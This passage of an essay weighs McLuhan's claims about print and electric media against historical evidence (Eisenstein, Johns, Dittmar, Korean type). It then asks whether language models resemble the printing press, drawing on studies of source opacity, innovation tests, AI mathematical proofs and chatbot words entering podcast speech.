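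Adrian Johns, a historian of science, disputed this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that print preserves a text only when people use it in certain ways. He described how much trouble the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, one of Eisenstein's own examples, had controlling his printed work. The two historians debated in *The American Historical Review* in February 2002, and *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) includes quotations from both sides. Eisenstein accused Johns of jumping over hundreds of years and confusing the first print shops with the industrial printing of four centuries later. Johns answered that he too thought the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history. He said he wanted to supplement her book by asking how people had made print reliable.

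Johns (2006) found support in the work of David McKitterick, a Cambridge librarian who had collected many cases of variation in early printed books. Printers often stopped the press to correct a mistake but still used the uncorrected sheets. The bibliographer Charlton Hinman compared dozens of copies of Shakespeare's First Folio and found hundreds of small differences among them.

According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field believe that Johns discredited Eisenstein's thesis. That verdict seems too harsh. Copies of one printed edition usually differ much less than manuscripts of one text do, and Blair Worden observed in *Pens and Heads* (London Review of Books) that Eisenstein was less insistent about fixity than Johns's criticisms might suggest. But Johns makes the better case about where the uniformity came from. Proofreaders, careful authors and rules within the trade had to produce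 it.

This is a bigger problem for McLuhan than for Eisenstein, because he treats uniformity as a property of the technology itself. Factories also had to work to achieve uniformity. American gunmakers of the early nineteenth century needed decades of work with gauges and inspectors before their parts were really interchangeable. The print shop and the factory therefore share the labour of making things uniform, which McLuhan leaves out.

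### Did print cause the factory?

In the Playboy interview, McLuhan says that "modern industrialism would be impossible" without phonetic literacy and the printing press. This could be true simply because it is hard to run an industrial economy without manuals, contracts and newspapers. His larger claim is that other trades adopted the printer's method. To support it, he needs examples of borrowing, such as a mill owner who copied a print shop, but he offers only similarities between printing and other trades.

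The history of printing doesn't support McLuhan's claim, because printers were slow to mechanize their own central task, typesetting, during most of the Industrial Revolution. Printing technology hardly changed from 1500 to 1800, and CircuitousRoot, a site on the history of type-making, notes that the methods of the 1830s were still close to those of the fifteenth century. Compositors picked letters out of a case until the Linotype, which cast a whole line of type from a keyboard, went into service at the *New York Tribune* in 1886. Spinning machines were more than a century old by then.

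Korea shows that a country could adopt movable type without industrializing soon afterward. Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, the date of the oldest surviving book printed with it. In the 1440s King Sejong's court introduced an alphabet, now called hangul, and soon had metal type for it, though printers cast the type in whole syllables. Korea therefore had a phonetic alphabet and metal type before Gutenberg finished his Bible, but it didn't industrialize until the twentieth century. Korean printing was largely a state enterprise, educated people preferred to write in Chinese, and there was no large commercial market for books. McLuhan's defenders can fairly say that these conditions blocked the effect of type, but this implies that the market helps to explain print's effects in Europe, whereas McLuhan wanted to explain the market as a result of print.

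The best statistical evidence for an economic effect comes from Dittmar's study. He identified 205 European cities that got a press between 1450 and 1500 and compared their population growth with that of other cities. He used population to measure prosperity because there are few records of city incomes. In the century before 1500, the printing cities had no significant growth advantage. From 1500 to 1600, they grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities, after he allowed for factors such as ports, universities, political capitals and initial size.

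Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the secret technique from Gutenberg's circle, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner. Distance from Mainz had not predicted growth before printing, and using distance from Paris, Venice or London instead gave no significant result. The Mainz method gives a much larger but very uncertain effect of 78 percentage points. The standard error is half the underlying estimate, so the usual margin of error only just excludes an effect close to zero.

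Dittmar's results bear on the claim that print caused later industry, but they support a different cause from McLuhan's. Most of the growth advantage of printing cities went to ports, and the effect in other cities was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar argues that printers sold merchants books on arithmetic, bookkeeping and foreign exchange, and that merchants in ports had the most use for them. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics text, was written for young men going into trade. On this account, the content of the books explains much of the growth, while McLuhan emphasized their form. The timing also fits his argument poorly, because the printing cities' advantage was smaller and statistically uncertain in the two centuries after 1600, when industrialization was approaching.

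Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which travelled mainly with skilled workers. His table offers suggestive evidence, since England industrialized first even though only three of its 165 historic cities had a press by 1500, compared with 56 of 406 in Italy and 40 of 245 in Germany.

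## Is AI another printing press, or what McLuhan called an electric technology?

McLuhan thought the age of printing and factories was already ending when he wrote about it. He classed the computer as an electric technology, along with the telegraph, radio and television, and separate from print. People who call AI a new printing press therefore disagree with him about what kind of technology a computer is, though few seem to do so deliberately.

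### Mechanical and electric media

According to McLuhan, mechanical work is done one step at a time, both in the print shop and on the assembly line. Electric technology carries information so fast that events in distant places affect one another almost at once. Kuhns includes a passage from page 30 in which McLuhan says that the present age, like "the most primitive society", lives in "a total field of simultaneous relations".

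Mechanical work is also segmented, so a worker can do one small job without knowing about the others. McLuhan says that under electric conditions people depend on one another too closely for that. In the closing chapter he applies the contrast to scholarship, writing that the mechanical age relied on a fixed, specialist point of view and took repetition as its test of truth. The modern method, he says, is to suspend judgment and look at a whole "field" of things acting on one another.

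McLuhan also thought that print kept its readers at a distance, while electric media involve people. He cites symbolist poems, which leave out connections that the reader has to supply, and Poe's detective stories, whose readers work on the case almost as co-authors. But this kind of involvement can't have needed electricity, because people read these works in print, and Poe's first detective story came out in 1841, three years before Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line from Washington to Baltimore.

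The book has much less on electric media than on print, a subject McLuhan left to a later volume, *Understanding Media*, but what it does have is mostly alarming. McLuhan writes that electromagnetic discoveries have put humanity in a "global village", a "single constricted space resonant with tribal drums" (p. 31). He finds this village frightening because "Terror is the normal state of any oral society", where everything affects everything else all the time (p. 32). Kuhns excerpts both passages. The claim about terror relies on the same kind of generalization about "primitive" people that makes Carothers such poor evidence. People now tend to use "global village" for a friendly, connected world, and Rossen, in *Marshall McLuhan, the Man Who Predicted the Internet in 1962*, describes it as a space where technology spread information to everyone.

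Kuhns records that, on the same page, McLuhan says the world has become "a computer, an electronic brain" instead of a vast library. McLuhan is adapting an idea of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought humanity was forming a shared layer of thought around the Earth. He adds that "as our senses have gone outside us, Big Brother goes inside", and predicts "panic terrors" unless people understand what is happening to them. The "brain" he has in mind is a network with people as its parts. He isn't forecasting AI, since he doesn't mention a machine that could write or reason by itself.

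McLuhan (1962) gives automation one sentence in the closing chapter, writing that its novelties are "creating workless and propertyless communities" and bringing new uncertainties (p. 275). He doesn't explain why people would lose their property as well as their jobs, or who would own the machines. His claim is also hard to reconcile with "total human interdependence", because it isn't clear who would depend on people without work or property.

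McLuhan had reservations about the end of print. On page 135, in a passage in Kuhns, he says "we must now work very hard to retain its achieved values", because the electronic age has little sympathy with them. He doesn't list the values there, but they probably include private judgment, authorship and detachment, which he connects with print elsewhere in the book.

### A quotation from somewhere else

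Writers who credit McLuhan with predicting the internet often quote a passage about the computer as "a research and communication instrument" that could improve retrieval, make mass library organization obsolete and supply people with tailored data. Rossen's article about a prediction made in 1962 quotes parts of it right after describing *The Gutenberg Galaxy*.

The passage almost certainly isn't from that book. One entry in Kuhns attributes it to *The Global Village*, by McLuhan and Bruce Powers, published in 1989 after McLuhan's death. Another places nearly the same words in a talk from October 1965, after a sentence about "the next medium". Kuhns also includes a version of the talk printed in 1967, which has that sentence but continues differently. The 1989 source seems more likely because the passage describes what the computer would enhance, make obsolete, retrieve and "flip" into,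 the four effects McLuhan asked about for every medium in his last years.

### A language model as a test case

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text. Its designers break writing into a fixed set of standard pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and picks the next, much as a compositor sets type. In this respect, the process is close to homogeneous segmentation.

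But to pick each token, the model compares many earlier pieces of the text with one another in parallel and uses patterns from its whole training text. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) calls the training text "a continuous statistical field", which is close to McLuhan's own vocabulary. The model also answers within seconds and responds to what the user has just written. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording, unlike buyers of the same printed edition, who get more or less the same page.

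A language model therefore seems to belong on both sides of McLuhan's contrast, but so do his own examples. A telegraph operator sends one dot or dash after another, and the television sets of 1962 drew their pictures line by line. McLuhan called both electric because of their speed and their effect on people, regardless of how the equipment worked. A language model is also electric by that standard. But he uses a different standard for print, which gives the printer's method of setting type as much weight as the reader's experience of the page. If he applied one standard throughout, either television would be partly mechanical or typesetting would matter much less.

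Chatbots fit McLuhan's global village less well. Villagers hear what everyone else is saying, but a person using a chatbot usually sits alone and gets a private answer. In this way, the user is like McLuhan's solitary reader of print.

McLuhan's idea that electric media bring back features of oral culture has better support. *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) compares language models with the Yugoslav epic singers in Albert Lord's book, the one McLuhan began with. The singers composed as they performed, at ten to twenty lines a minute, using stock phrases that fitted the metre rather than reciting from memory. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that a model generating text in a single pass is more like such a singer than like a writer, who can stop and revise. Like the singer's audience, the model's audience gets the words as soon as they are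 produced.

Varshney compares each stage of a singer's training to a stage in developing a language model. A boy first listens to older singers, as developers collect text. He then practises stock phrases until they come easily, as a model learns by predicting missing text. Finally, he sings for an audience and adjusts to its reactions, as developers adjust a model using people's judgments of its answers. Lord reported that singers who couldn't read had no clear notion of a word and thought in groups of sounds, which Varshney compares to tokens. He concludes that the model is "as illiterate as the singer of tales", and recalls that ChatGPT once said there were two *r*'s in "strawberry".

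The comparison explains well how a system can produce fluent new text without copying a fixed original. One obvious weakness is that the singers learned by ear and the models learned from writing. Varshney also concedes that models come closer to writers when they use extra computation to choose among several answers or edit one. He sets this aside as a later step added to the first pass, but leading models now commonly work through a hard problem at length before they answer, so the first pass is a smaller part of what they do. The comparison also likens the singer to the machine, whereas McLuhan's claim was about people, and most people still read a chatbot's answers silently from a screen.

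### What do people mean by a new printing press?

In the closing chapter of *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, McLuhan warns that people in the middle of a revolution expect "a larger or greatly improved version of the immediate past". His example was the belief that television was a variation on film. The warning applies to anyone comparing AI with earlier technologies, and also to McLuhan himself, because he understood computers through the telegraph and television.

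Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in March 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that others have built up. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Their argument doesn't depend on McLuhan's theory of the senses.

The journalist Jeff Jarvis draws on McLuhan more directly. In *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), he takes up a theory developed by Danish scholars that the age of print was an interruption between two periods in which communication was more like conversation. On that theory, chatbots would belong to the period after print, a view close to McLuhan's.

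The historian Ada Palmer prefers to describe AI as one part of a single computer revolution. On that view, AI might be more like the newspaper than the printing press, a later product of an existing technology. The press dated from the 1450s, but printed pamphlets became a political force in the 1520s, and the first printed newspaper appeared in 1605.

Sonja Drimmer, a historian of medieval manuscripts, objects to the common claim that print "democratized knowledge". Most Europeans in 1500 couldn't read, many books were in Latin, and some of the first things Gutenberg printed were indulgences for the Church. Wider access to knowledge depended on schools, prices and laws as well as presses. Anyone who expects AI to have the same effect therefore needs to explain what will fill the role that schools did.

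Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google and don't cite McLuhan, offer a way to sort such claims. They argue that the comparison with print could be about how widely information spreads, how quickly culture changes or who loses authority, and that each version suggests a different policy. They ask which activity a technology intervenes in, what principle it uses to organize knowledge there, and what mechanism puts that principle into practice. A card catalogue and a search engine, for example, use different mechanisms but follow the same principle, since both point to where information is.

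They then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people and institutions. For the press, they count the ability to make thousands of identical copies as structural. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also took translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. This is a good correction to McLuhan, who tends to write as if type would produce nationalism and the market given enough time. But identical copies are a less secure example of a structural consequence than they suggest, because printers had to do so much work to make their copies agree.

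Qadri and colleagues apply the method to finding information. An index points the reader to a source with an address and an author, so the reader can check it. A language model blends its sources before it produces an answer, so they argue that losing track of sources is built into how the model works. Readers also lose the chance of coming across something useful nearby. And they lose the context they need to interpret a statement, since a claim from a scientific paper and one from a chat forum can appear in the same prose.

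Some systems first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. Qadri and colleagues say this only reduces the problem, because the user still reads the model's version rather than the source. Their claim seems too strong. A historian's footnoted summary is also a new text made from older ones, and readers accept it because they can follow the notes. If a model's links lead to documents that support what it wrote, the system keeps much of the value of an index. Researchers can measure whether the links do this.

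Their other case is summarizing knowledge. Readers can challenge an encyclopedia's editors and named contributors, but nobody signs a model's answer, which reflects what was common in its training text, as adjusted by later training. The model may also give a smooth summary of a subject on which experts disagree, without showing which views it left out. In McLuhan's account, print made authors easier to identify, and AI summaries would reverse that effect.

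Qadri and colleagues consider these problems structural, so they think labels and disclosure rules can't remove them. They suggest restricting some models to searching and summarizing fixed databases that people can audit. They admit that the boundary is debatable, since models might be less opaque if companies published their training data or invested more in studying how models work. They end by calling opacity one of several defaults that are "still choices", which is hard to reconcile with calling it structural, unless they mean that people can choose a different mechanism. Still, their list of what is worth keeping is more useful than McLuhan's appeal on page 135, because it names specific things, such as sources a reader can trace.

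### Can models discover anything?

Print spreads discoveries but doesn't make them. The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued the same of language models in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They said models are best seen as cultural technologies like writing, print and libraries, which are very good at passing on what people already know.

They tested this with everyday objects. Someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. People associate the lid with coffee, but the pot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, and adults 96 percent. The models of the time were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but were much worse at finding the new use and tended to pick the lid.

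In related work, four-year-olds worked out which blocks lit up a virtual machine by trying different blocks on it. Language models given written descriptions of the children's results struggled to do the same. Yiu and colleagues thought this kind of discovery requires contact with the world, though the "(yet)" in their title leaves open whether models could manage it later.

Results in mathematics have since contradicted the broad version of their view. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). It published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models can't have copied the proof from their training text, because nobody had found one. In the same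 month OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory without matter, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and Yam News (November 2026) lists the other half, the "mass gap", as still open. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

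These proofs leave open Yiu and colleagues' main question, whether AI models can learn about causes by acting on the world, because a mathematician can test a proof without doing so. But their evidence comes from models of 2023 and earlier, so it provides little evidence about current ones. Either way, the comparison with print fails here, because printing presses did not produce new theorems.

### Chatbot words in human speech

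Researchers can now measure a small part of what McLuhan meant when he quoted William Blake's line "they became what they beheld". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in unscripted speech. Their latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, with data up to April 2026. They chose speech because speakers have to produce the words themselves, while writers may paste them in from a chatbot.

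To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they combined the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 31 percent in business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13 of them.

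An experiment with 496 people helps show that chatbots can cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly kept to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed the pattern.

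Yakura and colleagues say that chatbots pass on language more as oral cultures do than as print does, because they rebuild an answer each time instead of copying it. They also say that having many people talk to a few systems is closer to early broadcasting. Both comparisons would have fit McLuhan's thinking. So would the participants' failure to notice, since he thought the people most involved in a new technology were the least aware of its effects.

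The later history of "delve" fits McLuhan's argument less well. Its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the estimated level after the word became known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models began to avoid it. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common. People seem to have resisted the influence once they noticed it, and OpenAI could change it by changing the model. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, the rise of "delve" was contingent.

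The study covers English-speaking podcasters, and the experiment lasted a single session. It also measures vocabulary, which is very different from how people perceive or reason. A closer test of McLuhan's ideas would look for habits that people pick up from any chatbot, regardless of the words it uses most, such as expecting an immediate answer or no longer asking who wrote something.
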